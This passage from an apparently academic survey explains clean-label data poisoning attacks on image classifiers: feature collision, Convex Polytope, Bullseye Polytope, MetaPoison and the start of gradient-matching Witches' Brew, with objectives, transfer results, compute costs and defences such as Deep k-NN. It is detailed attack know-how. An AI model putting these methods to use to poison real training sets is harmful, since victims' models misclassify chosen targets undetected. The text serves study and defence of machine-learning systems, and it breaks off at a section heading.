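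Geiping and colleagues group watermarking with label flipping as methods that succeed but are easy to detect, and contrast both with clean-label attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the Poison Frogs attack with 50 poisons and 30% watermarks, retraining for 20 epochs instead of 10. It succeeded in 92% of trials, but in only 7% when they capped pixel changes at 8, and in 4% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more modern network. The watermarked attack therefore depends on visible changes to the images, and perhaps on the weakness of the small AlexNet.

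### Removing one ingredient at a time

The full attack has three parts: the optimisation that produces the collision, the watermark, and the variety of base images. Shafahi and colleagues tested whether each was necessary by removing one at a time, using 50 poisons in every test. The full attack succeeded, mostly within the first epoch of retraining, while every reduced version failed.

This ablation used one target, an airplane that the clean network classified as an airplane with about 70% probability. One target is weak evidence that the attack always needs all three ingredients. The evidence for the watermark is stronger, because Huang and colleagues later repeated the comparison in the same fine-tuning setting and also found that the method failed without it. The two groups share members, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

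The attack failed when all 50 poisons were made from the same frog image. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, in which the network sees many altered versions of one image under its correct label and becomes robust to such alterations. Another reason, compatible with theirs, comes from the toy network, where copies of one poison pull the target no further than a single poison does.

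Without the optimisation, the training set contained 50 different frogs with a faint airplane blended into each, and this was not enough for the attack to work. A likely reason, though Shafahi and colleagues don't give it, is that the clean network already classified many of these images as frogs, so training had little to correct and had little effect on the features. In the toy network, blending 30% of the target into a frog with a feature of $-1$ gives an image with a feature of $-0.1$. This is already on the frog side, and training needs to lower it by only 0.9 instead of 3.

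On this reading, the collision still matters when the victim trains every layer, but for a different reason. When the feature extractor is frozen, the collision ties the target's label to the poison's. Training every layer breaks the collision, but because the collision puts the poisons on the wrong side of the decision boundary, training has to move them a long way, and the watermark makes the target move with them.

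### Why collisions fail from scratch

Huang and colleagues later tried feature-collision poisons on networks trained from random weights, and none of the attacks succeeded. They explain that the attacker must know the feature extractor and that the extractor must not change much after the poisons enter the training set. Training from scratch violates both requirements.

In the single-poison experiment, where the extractor was free to change, training on the poison under its correct label moved the poison's features away from the target's. Zhu and colleagues offer a related explanation for end-to-end fine-tuning. All the poisons come from one class, and a whole deep network probably generalises well enough to tell that class from the target, while a linear layer on fixed features may be unable to. Neither group demonstrated this in a network trained from scratch, but it is reasonable to expect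 the same there, because such a network trains for longer and its features change far more than they can in ten epochs of very small steps.

The missing extractor is a problem of its own, and it arises before training has had any chance to undo a collision. Zhu and colleagues state that two images which lie close together in one extractor's feature space need not do so in another's. In the two-pixel network, suppose the victim's training produces $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The original target now has a feature of 3 and the original poison a feature of 1. In fact, the difference between them is

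$$f(t)-f(p) = 2\,(w_1-w_2)$$

so these two images collide only if the two weights happen to be equal. For the victim's network, the poison may then be just a slightly noisy picture of a frog with the right label, which gives training little to correct.

Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on similar data share some weaknesses, so a collision computed on a surrogate's feature extractor might partly carry over to the victim's.

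The watermark carries over more directly. In any linear extractor, a 30% blend closes 30% of the gap between the two features. With $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$, the watermarked poison has a feature of 1.6, compared with 1 for the plain one and 3 for the target. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the visible alteration to the image depends less on knowing the victim's extractor than the other alteration does.

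Another difficulty is that the weights change throughout training, but the attacker computes the collision for only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues say that in gradient matching, the match should ideally hold for any weights the network has during training. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made by their own method on a single surrogate overfitted to that network's weights at that epoch. Both papers make this point about other attacks, so applying it to feature collision is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the collision objective contains only one extractor.

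Relabelling the target requires a collision only at the end of training, but the poisons can influence the final extractor only through the training steps before it. During most of those steps, the weights are far from the ones the attacker used to compute the collision, and the attack's objective does not make the poisons useful at those weights.

Researchers still test the method under the conditions it was designed for. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training sets, tests a feature-collision attacker who knows the pretrained extractor that the victim will fine-tune.

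When a poison fails against a model trained from scratch, all the difficulties are present at once, so we can't tell from the failure how much each one contributes. The fine-tuning experiment separates them better because the attacker had the exact starting weights and the victim's small learning rate kept the network close to them. The single poison still failed, so knowing the starting feature extractor exactly was not enough once training could change it.

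## Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope: collisions for an unknown feature extractor

A collision in one feature extractor may not hold in another, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's extractor can't rely on one, even if the victim freezes the extractor. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues proposed Convex Polytope, which places several poisons around the target in feature space instead of moving each one onto it. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) changed the method so that the target lies in the middle of the poisons.

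### Colliding in several networks at once

The obvious remedy is to train several surrogate models and look for poisons that collide with the target in all of them. Zhu and colleagues built this version of feature collision to compare with their own method. With $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|f^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})-f^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

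The denominator keeps a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum.

Small changes to an image can't easily achieve this, because a feature vector has hundreds or thousands of entries and each poison has to match all of the target's entries in every surrogate. Zhu and colleagues found that the optimisation often made the target visible in the poisons. When they altered pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. Even poisons that collide with the target in every surrogate may miss it in the victim's network.

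### The polytope objective

Convex Polytope only requires that some weighted average of the poisons' features equal the target's:

$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\,\{x_p^{(j)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}f^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}=1,\qquad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

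The last condition is the usual perturbation bound. A convex combination is an average with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the convex polytope of the poisons is the set of all such averages. Two poisons give a line segment and three give a triangle. The weights can differ between surrogates, so the target doesn't need to be at the same place in every polytope.

In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the target is a frog and the poisons are ships. Write $t$ for the target's features in the victim's network and $p_j$ for those of poison $j$. A linear last layer labels a feature vector $z$ "ship" if $v_a\cdot z+d_a>0$ for every other class $a$, where $v_a$ and $d_a$ are the differences between the weights and bias terms of "ship" and those of class $a$. If the layer labels every poison "ship" and $t=\sum_j c_j p_j$, then

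$$v_a\cdot t+d_a=\sum_j c_j\,(v_a\cdot p_j+d_a)>0$$

because the weights sum to one and a weighted average of positive numbers is positive. The layer must therefore label the target "ship" as well. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse: if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier gets all the poisons right and still doesn't call the target a ship.

For example, suppose the extractor computes two features, which are $(2,2)$ for the target and $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$ for the two poisons. Each poison is about 2.8 units from the target, so neither collides with it, but the target is halfway between them. If the last layer scores "ship" against "frog" as $2z_1+z_2-3$, the poisons score 1 and 5 and the target scores 3. Any linear layer that gives both poisons a positive score also gives the target a positive score.

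The guarantee rarely applies exactly in the victim's network. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a space that has hundreds, so a small difference between extractors almost always moves the target off the polytope. The argument for better transfer therefore assumes that an attack can succeed without an exact match, whenever the remaining distance is below some $\rho$. A polytope attack then works if the target is within $\rho$ of any point between the poisons, which is a larger region than the collision attack's, where the target must be within $\rho$ of one of the poisons.

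To solve the problem, Zhu and colleagues find the best weights for the current poisons, take one gradient step on the pixels, and clip any change that exceeds the bound. They repeat this for up to 4,000 rounds, with the bound set at 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 (25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale).

### Surrogates and the first transfer tests

Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates in their main test. They trained each of six architectures three times, with a different dropout rate each time. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, and the researchers left it on while making the poisons, so the algorithm used slightly different networks in every round. This gave some of the variety of a much larger collection without the extra memory.

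Zhu and colleagues pretrained the surrogates and the victims' extractors on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a new last layer for each victim on 500 other images, 50 per class. Five of the 50 ship images were poisons, which made up 1% of the fine-tuning set. For each of 50 target frog images, they made new poisons from the same five ship images and tested them on eight victims. Six victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates but had different weights, while the other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures that no surrogate used.

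Convex Polytope succeeded close to half the time or more against most victims, while feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any. But the attacker in these tests had the exact images used to train the victim's extractor. When Zhu and colleagues trained the surrogates on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, the attack still worked against some victims. Aghakhani and colleagues later measured an average success rate of only 20% to 25% in that situation, for both Convex Polytope and their own method.

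### Several layers for end-to-end fine-tuning

This form of Convex Polytope almost always failed when the victims retrained every layer. It failed on every target against ResNet50, even though ResNet50 was one of the surrogates, and did best against ResNet18, which was not a surrogate. ResNet18 is the smaller of the two, which fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that whole deep networks generalise too well for the attack.

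"Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets" builds polytopes at several depths. It divides each surrogate network into blocks and applies the objective to every block's output, so the target has to lie within the poisons' polytope in early features as well as final ones. The paper argues that a linear classifier generalises worse on early features, so the target is more likely to stray from its own class there. The networks formed by cutting a surrogate off after each block also act as extra surrogates.

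The change may work partly like the watermark in Poison Frogs, because early features are closer to the pixels. Zhu and colleagues don't make this comparison.

With polytopes at several depths, the attack's success rate exceeded 60% against every victim that shared an architecture with a surrogate. The poisons still rarely transferred to GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs more from the surrogates' architectures. These victims started from pretrained weights and used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, so "end-to-end training" again means fine-tuning.

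### Moving the target to the centre

Once the target is just inside the polytope, the Convex Polytope loss is zero and gives the optimiser no reason to move it further in. The target therefore tends to stay near an edge. Aghakhani and colleagues removed the choice of weights and set all of them to $1/k$:

$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

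with the same perturbation bound. This loss is zero only if the target's features equal the plain average of the poisons' features in every surrogate.

The two-feature example shows why the centre is safer. The poisons at $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$ have the target at their midpoint. If both move along the same line to $(1.6,2.4)$ and $(5.6,-1.6)$, the target is still on the segment between them, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so both pairs meet Convex Polytope's objective equally well. But if the victim's extractor puts the target at $(1,3)$ instead of $(2,2)$ and leaves the poisons where they were, the target is still between the first pair but outside the segment between the second. A last layer that predicts "ship" when the first feature exceeds 1.3 then labels both poisons in the second pair correctly and the target as a frog.

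Equal weights also help when the victim fails to learn some of the poisons. If the target is at the centre, its score is the plain average of the poisons' scores, which can be positive even if one of them is negative. With scores of $-1$ and 5, equal weights give the target a score of 2, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give it $-0.4$. In one set of tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, the victims classified only about 84% of the poisons as ships, so the guarantee's condition often failed for at least one of the five.

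To check that the centring mattered, and not just the fixed weights, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with several other fixed sets of weights, from very uneven to nearly equal. More even weights generally gave higher success, especially on architectures that no surrogate used. They measured evenness by entropy, which is at most 2.32 bits for five weights. The weights in Convex Polytope settled at about 1.70 bits, equivalent to spreading the weight equally over a little more than three of the five poisons. Those weights start out equal, but each update favours the poisons already closest to the target.

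Zhu and colleagues had considered equal weights and thought that they turned Convex Polytope into feature collision. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because feature collision pulls each poison towards the target separately, while Bullseye Polytope constrains only the poisons' average. The poisons at $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$ have a Bullseye loss of zero because their average is the target, although both are far from it.

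### The reported gains

Aghakhani and colleagues report that in end-to-end fine-tuning, Bullseye Polytope ran 12 times faster than Convex Polytope and improved success by an average of 26.75 percentage points over eight victim models. They used the same frogs, ships and 500-image fine-tuning set as Zhu and colleagues. They crafted the poisons on 12 surrogate models from four architectures, and four of the victims had other architectures. Both attacks built polytopes at several network depths and stopped after 1,500 rounds.

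Equal weights account for 18.25 of those points. The other 8.5 came from averaging each poison's features over three random draws of dropout, which made the loss less noisy. Aghakhani and colleagues found that this averaging didn't help Convex Polytope and left it out of that method. Stopping early may also explain some of the gap, since Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 rounds and Bullseye Polytope generally converges faster. Neither method worked against GoogLeNet.

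Convex Polytope took 1,180 minutes and the three-draw version of Bullseye Polytope took 98, which gives the factor of 12. For the one-draw version, Aghakhani and colleagues report 15 minutes, but they also say that Convex Polytope took 36 times as long, which would imply about 33 minutes. Bullseye Polytope is faster because it doesn't have to search for weights. In the test against frozen extractors, that search took 15 of the roughly 17 hours of a full Convex Polytope run.

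Independent timings also show a large difference. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed over an hour for each Convex Polytope attack, 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 seconds for feature collision. They left Convex Polytope out of their study because it was too slow for the thousands of attacks they had to run.

Against frozen extractors, the gain in success was smaller. The version with three draws led Convex Polytope by 7.44 points, averaged over the whole optimisation. The lead was 8.56 points when the surrogates' training images half overlapped with the victim's, and close to zero when there was no overlap.

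### How far the results generalise

Most of these comparisons use one pair of classes. Aghakhani and colleagues also ran Bullseye Polytope on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair and eight victims with frozen extractors. Average success was 40.83%, compared with 47.25% for the 50 frogs, so the standard frog-to-ship pair was only a little easier than average. Success varied greatly between pairs: victims classified frogs as ships in 35 of 40 cases but never classified ships as frogs. These small samples can mislead, since the 35 of 40 covers only the first five of the 50 frogs, and success on all 50 was far lower. Xu and colleagues likewise found that Bullseye Polytope does much worse on targets that clean networks classify correctly and confidently throughout training.

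After 800 rounds, success against frozen extractors rose from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. The extra poisons did not bring the poisons' average closer to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that attacks mostly fail because clean frog images lie very near the target in the victim's feature space, and a larger set of poisons is more likely to outnumber them there.

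Larger changes to the images helped only up to a point. With five poisons, the success rate was 4.5% at a bound of 2.55 on the 0 to 255 scale, 33% at 7.65 and 42.5% at 25.5. Tripling the bound again raised it only to 43.25%. Aghakhani and colleagues concede that their usual bound of 25.5 leaves noticeable noise on the poisons. The attack is therefore more convincingly clean-label at 7.65, where it kept most of its success.

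"Bullseye Polytope" also tests whether the attack can work on photographs the attacker has never seen. Using pictures of cars taken from all sides, it centres the poisons on the average features of five views of a car instead of the features of one view. With frozen extractors, this raised success on other views of the same car by over 16 points, to 49.56%, with no extra poisons.

Poisons that surround a frog in feature space have frogs for neighbours, so a defender can detect them with Deep k-NN, which removes any training image whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Checking only the nearest neighbour cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 37.25% to 6.75%, but Bullseye Polytope's fell less, from 42.5% to 20.5%. Checking ten neighbours stopped both attacks almost completely, but also removed about 21 of 500 clean images. But with ten poisons, Bullseye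 Polytope still succeeded 26.5% of the time at that setting.

### The need for a pretrained extractor

The attacks still do far better when the attacker knows the extractor. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the attacker just one pretrained network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time if the victim froze that same network and 8.5% if the victim used a different one. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 33% to 7%. Centring the target therefore doesn't make up for having only one surrogate, at least under the small perturbation bound of 8 in those tests.

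Bullseye Polytope's advantage over Poison Frogs is largest with a known extractor. *SAGE* reports success rates of 95% to 100% for Bullseye Polytope and 15% to 35% for feature collision in this setting. A likely reason is that the cap on pixel changes can keep each poison from reaching the target in feature space, but the average of poisons that miss in different directions can still be close to it.

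Goldblum and colleagues class both polytope attacks with feature collision and consider all three well suited to victims who fine-tune a pretrained model. Because the polytope attacks use several surrogates and several layers, they can still work when the victim's extractor differs somewhat from the surrogates or shifts during fine-tuning. But, as with feature collision, neither objective accounts for how the poisons will change the victim's extractor. Neither attack was designed for a victim who trains from scratch. Bullseye Polytope almost always failed against such victims on CIFAR-10, but later did unexpectedly well in one test on TinyImageNet.

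## MetaPoison: computing poisons through the training process

The inner half of the bilevel problem is the victim's training, so the problem accounts for how the poisons change the victim's feature extractor, which feature collision and the polytope attacks do not. Huang and colleagues returned to this problem with MetaPoison. The attacker simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, measures how they affect the target, and adjusts the poisons' pixels accordingly, using 24 surrogate networks. The resulting poisons worked on networks trained from random weights.

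### Back-gradient optimisation

Attackers had a shortcut for simple learners with a convex loss. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the solution, which gives a formula for how the solution moves when a poison changes. But the attacker has to solve a linear system with one unknown per model parameter, and the formula is accurate only if training has converged almost exactly. Neither requirement can be met in practice for deep networks.

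Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, treated training as a fixed number of gradient steps instead. They ran the steps forwards, measured the attacker's loss, and worked back through the steps one at a time. Let $d_\theta$ be the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the current weights, and $d_x$ its derivative with respect to the poison's pixels. Each backward step updates both:

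$$d_x \leftarrow d_x - \alpha\, d_\theta^{\top}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t), \qquad d_\theta \leftarrow d_\theta - \alpha\, d_\theta^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The first update adds the poison's effect on the training step, and the second carries the derivative back to the weights before that step. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them by running gradient descent in reverse.

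Geiping and colleagues cite this work for the point that exact optimisation has to pass through the whole of training. But its method cuts training short, as a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues pointed out. It used 200 steps for a network with ten hidden neurons and 60 for a logistic regression model classifying handwritten digits.

In most of the tests, the attacker tried to raise the model's overall error and could give the poisons wrong labels. On a spam-filtering task, poisons making up 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of the small neural network to 25%. Muñoz-González and colleagues then attacked a convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisons barely raised its error. Under the same conditions, poisons made for a logistic regression model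 raised its error from 2% to 4.3%.

They concluded that deep networks "seem to be more resilient", at least in this simple case, and that the question needed a more systematic study. The evidence was thin, and on a malware-detection task the small neural network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. But aiming to raise overall error probably made the attack harder. Huang and colleagues later tried to raise overall error with MetaPoison and added only a few percentage points. They suggest that a loss covering many images constrains the poisons more than a loss on one target does.

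### Two training steps ahead

MetaPoison starts from a surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$ and takes two ordinary training steps on batches that mix clean images with the poisons $X_p$. If $g_k(X_p)$ is the gradient of the batch's training loss at the weights $\theta_k$, the steps are

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, g_k(X_p), \qquad k = 0, 1$$

The attacker then computes the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, which is negative if the network with weights $\theta_2$ gives the target the adversarial label and positive otherwise. The poisons' pixels move in the direction that lowers this loss:

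$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta_2)$$

The poisons affect $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ only through the two training steps, so the derivative has to pass back through both. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\alpha\,\big[M_1 + (I-\alpha H_1)M_0\big]^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

where $M_k$ describes how $g_k$ changes with the poisons' pixels and $H_1$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta_1$. The $M_1$ term is the poisons' direct effect on the second step. The $M_0$ term is their effect on the first step, corrected for the fact that the first step also changes the gradient used in the second.

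The two-pixel network from the discussion of Poison Frogs shows what this optimisation rewards. Its feature is $w\cdot x$ with $w=(1,1)$, the airplane target is $t=(2,0)$, and the poison $p=(0,2)$ has the label "frog". With cross-entropy loss, one training step on the poison changes the target's feature by

$$-\alpha\,\sigma(w\cdot p)\,(p\cdot t)$$

where $\sigma(w\cdot p)$ is the probability the network gives to the poison being an airplane. This factor is large when the network misclassifies the poison, which is what a collision achieves. The other factor, $p\cdot t$, is the overlap between the two images, which is what the watermark supplies. Poison Frogs handles the two separately, with an opacity that the attacker sets by hand, while a lookahead optimises their product. At $p=(0,2)$ the overlap is zero, and the derivative of the product with respect to the poison's pixels is $\sigma(2)\,t\approx(1.76,\,0)$.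 The attacker's first update therefore brightens the pixel that the target uses, much as a watermark would.

The second step matters because the first corrects part of the network's mistake on the poison, which weakens the poison's effect on the target. A one-step lookahead misses this correction, which may be why Huang and colleagues found one step clearly worse than two. Between two and nine steps made little difference, and twelve did slightly better, so they used two to save computation. For small $\alpha$, a one-step lookahead amounts to increasing the inner product of the training gradient and the target's gradient, and Geiping and colleagues later designed their attack to align these gradients directly.

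Huang and colleagues considered a lookahead over all of training impossible, because it would not fit in any machine's memory and the derivatives would probably vanish or explode. The memory problem has since become less severe. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that computes exact derivatives through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters, and applies it to poisoning that lowers accuracy. But the method also involves designing training procedures that make these derivatives useful, and a poisoner can't redesign the victim's training. Even an exact derivative would also describe only one training run.

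MetaPoison allows a perturbation of up to 8 for each pixel value, plus a slight recolouring that maps each colour in an image to a nearby one. Together, these can change a pixel value by more than 8.

### Why the attack needs many surrogates

When Huang and colleagues trained the poisons together with a single network, the poisons overfitted to the weights from its last epochs and lost their effect on freshly initialised weights.

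MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates with different random weights, trained for different numbers of epochs, so that some have barely started while others have trained for more than 20. In each of 60 rounds, the attacker runs the two-step lookahead on a copy of every surrogate and updates the poisons using the average of the results. Every surrogate then trains for one more epoch, and any that has passed the last epoch in the range restarts with new random weights. Each round thus optimizes the poisons against networks at many stages of early training.

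Random batches complicate this procedure. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a batch of 125 contains one or two poisons on average, and often none. The algorithm therefore goes through the whole dataset, stores each poison's derivative when its batch comes up, and updates all the poisons at the end.

Poisons made on a single surrogate were ineffective. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at about 24. Re-initialising the surrogates mattered less. Poisons succeeded 60% of the time with re-initialisation and 51% of the time when each surrogate kept its original initial weights. Huang and colleagues call this gain modest but significant. With 100 victim runs per method, though, the 9-point difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error. A small effect would not be surprising, since the 24 surrogates already start from different weights.

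One reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked whether the attack's advantage came from the bilevel formulation or from the ensemble. The ablation shows that the lookahead fails without the ensemble, but it does not show how well a simpler objective would do with the same 24 networks.

The poisons' effect accumulates over many training steps. In a test with frog poisons and an airplane target, the average adversarial loss after two training steps fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds of crafting, then levelled off. It never became negative, so two steps on the poisons were not enough, on average, to change the target's label. Victim models trained on the poisons for many thousands of steps did misclassify the target, and their error rate on it kept rising up to 200 rounds of crafting, long after the two-step loss had levelled off. An attacker therefore can't judge the poisons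 by that loss alone and has to test them by training victim models.

### Fine-tuning without collisions

Huang and colleagues first compared MetaPoison with Poison Frogs in end-to-end fine-tuning, using a similar small AlexNet and 30 random targets for each of two class pairs. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, whereas Poison Frogs had reached about 60% with 50. Both methods used 30% watermarks in this comparison, and MetaPoison ran without its recolouring. Unlike Poison Frogs, MetaPoison also succeeded without watermarks.

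In a successful attack with five poisons, the poisons' features in the pretrained network did not collide with the target's or even lie among those of the target's class. Fine-tuning still moved the target across the decision boundary. Huang and colleagues infer that neighbour-based defences such as Deep k-NN may work less well against MetaPoison.

The result is consistent with the two-pixel network, where equal starting features did not by themselves help the attacker. But the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the last feature layer, and poisons can resemble the target in ways such a plot doesn't show.

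### Results from random weights

For the main experiments, Huang and colleagues inserted the poisons into CIFAR-10 and trained each victim from random weights for 200 epochs. They used the first ten test images of the target class as targets and trained six victims per target, or 60 victims per setting. An attack counted as a success only if the victim gave the target the adversarial label.

With a budget of 1%, or 500 images, success ranged from 40% to 90% across the architectures and class pairs. ResNet20, a residual network with 20 layers, labelled the target birds as dogs in 72% of cases. Success rates fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, although a single altered dog image occasionally poisoned a ResNet20. Overall accuracy hardly changed except at a budget of 10%.

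Huang and colleagues tested feature-collision poisons on models trained from scratch. The poisons had a 0% success rate at every budget, though this test covered only the dog-and-bird pair. Geiping and colleagues later had some success with a collision objective, using a shallow network and larger pixel changes.

The sixty victims share ten targets, and some targets are much easier than others, so the results are less certain than sixty independent trials would be. When Huang and colleagues used poisoned frogs to attack 20 airplanes, success depended heavily on the airplane. They also tested every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, using a tenth of the training data and a budget of 10%. The attack worked to some extent on every pair, and the two standard pairs were about average.

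Whether the attack succeeds also depends on chance in the victim model's training. Of 300 victims trained on one set of 500 poisoned dog images, about half misclassified the target bird. In another test, victims with a 0.5% poison budget stayed near the boundary between success and failure for most of training, while nearly all of those with a 5% budget ended up misclassifying the target. Their training and validation accuracy looked the same as that of clean models throughout, so someone monitoring only the accuracy curves could not have noticed the attack.

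Huang and colleagues plotted the features in each layer of a network that had been trained from scratch and successfully attacked. In the earlier layers, the poisons lay among images of the target's class. The poisons and the target moved to the poison class only in the last feature layer. The poisons seem to share features with the target that the network does not learn to separate. Although MetaPoison does not optimize for a feature collision, it may produce some of the same resemblance between poisons and target, in a form that survives training.

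The results also depend on how the attacker chose the poisons. In the experiments that varied the budget, Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and inserted a subset. They found that 500 poisons drawn from such a set did better than 500 made on their own, and suggest that a larger set makes the optimisation easier. An attacker can therefore still succeed if only some of the poisons reach the victim's dataset.

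The attacker can design the adversarial loss for almost any goal, so the poisons need not come from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. With a 10% budget, altered bird images made victim models misclassify another bird in 100% of cases, and altered airplane images did the same for another airplane in 95%. A person could in principle avoid recognition this way by submitting altered photographs of themselves. When the 10% was spread over all ten classes, victim models gave the target the attacker's chosen wrong label 40% to 50% of the time.

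### Unknown architectures and a commercial service

The default victims used the same training settings as the surrogates, with no data augmentation or weight decay. Huang and colleagues then changed the victim's learning rate, batch size and regularisation, and added random crops and flips. Some changes lowered the success rate, but none stopped the attack. Geiping and colleagues later measured a success rate of 42.5% on a larger network with standard training, so the best rates above probably overstate what an attacker could achieve.

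Poisons also transferred between architectures, though unevenly. Those made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two networks, but those made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that the VGG13 poisons are less general because that network lacks batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training.

MetaPoison also tests the attack on Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a service that hides the architecture and training settings from its customers. The researchers uploaded CIFAR-10 data containing poisons made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models for ten target birds. At a budget of 0.5%, the attack succeeded in over 15% of cases, though 15% of 20 models is only three. This small test shows that the attack can work without the attacker knowing the victim's architecture or training settings.

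A reviewer of the MetaPoison paper proposed training several models and taking a majority vote as a simple defence when the attack succeeds less than half the time. This would protect targets that most of the models classify correctly, but not a target that is unusually easy to attack and that most of them get wrong. There can be a few such targets even when the average success rate is low. Another reviewer objected that the attacker needs the entire training set. The lookahead does train on the clean images along with the poisons, and the AutoML test also used a public dataset that the attacker already had.

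### What the attack costs

Huang and colleagues report that making 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 takes about 6 GPU-hours. They also count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison:

$$2 \text{ steps}\times 2 \text{ (differentiating through them)}\times 60 \text{ rounds}\times 24 \text{ surrogates} = 5{,}760$$

MetaPoison makes 5,760 passes per poison, fewer than the 12,000 rounds Poison Frogs used for its poisons in end-to-end fine-tuning. But MetaPoison's count understates its computation, because it leaves out surrogate training and the clean images that share each batch with the poisons. Each lookahead step goes through the whole dataset, so 5,760 passes per poison also means work equivalent to about 5,760 epochs of training.

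Geiping and colleagues count this work in epochs and include the surrogates' training. They add one ordinary training step to the two lookahead steps in each round, and then the epochs needed to stagger the surrogates at the start:

$$(2+1)\times 2\times 60\times 24 \;+\; (0+1+\dots+23) = 8{,}640+276 = 8{,}916$$

Their paper prints 253 for the second sum, which gives a total of 8,893, but the slip hardly matters. It matters more whether the factor of 2 should apply to the surrogates' ordinary training, which needs no differentiation through earlier steps. Without the factor there, the total would be 7,476 epochs.

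The two accounts are compatible. Six hours for 8,900 epochs would mean about 2.4 seconds per epoch, which is plausible for a six-layer network on 32-by-32-pixel images. But the victim trains for 200 epochs, so the attacker does about as much work as 45 full training runs. An attacker can avoid some of this work by storing surrogates and reusing them for other targets, but each new target still requires the lookahead steps.

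MetaPoison needs more computation as the dataset and the network grow, even if the number of poisons stays the same. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it would need more than 500 GPU-days to poison a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has over a million training images.

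## Witches' Brew: matching gradients instead of features

In Geiping and colleagues' attack, the attacker takes one trained network, keeps its weights fixed, and alters the poisons until training on them would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled target. This requires neither MetaPoison's 24 surrogates nor its simulated training steps. The poisons work on networks that the victim trains from scratch, including large networks trained on ImageNet.

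### Imitating the mislabelled target

If an attacker could put the target in the training set under the adversarial label, every update on that example would include the gradient

$$a(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t;\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

and a step against this gradient makes the network more likely to give the target the adversarial label. This works for any random start and any order of batches, because the example supplies the right gradient for whatever weights the network has at that moment.

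Training uses the image only through this gradient. If some correctly labelled images produced the same gradient, they would change the weights in the same way. Geiping and colleagues therefore look for perturbations $\Delta_i$ such that

$$a(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

If this held throughout training, every step that lowered the loss on the poisons would also lower the adversarial loss, which is the target's loss under the adversarial label. In their conference slides, Geiping and colleagues call this drop a side effect of ordinary training.

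The poisons all come from the adversarial label's class. With cross-entropy loss, a training step on an image raises the last layer's bias for that image's label and lowers it for every other class. If the attacker wants a fish classified as a dog, only training steps on images labelled "dog" raise the bias for "dog", as a step on the fish mislabelled "dog" would.

### Matching direction and ignoring length

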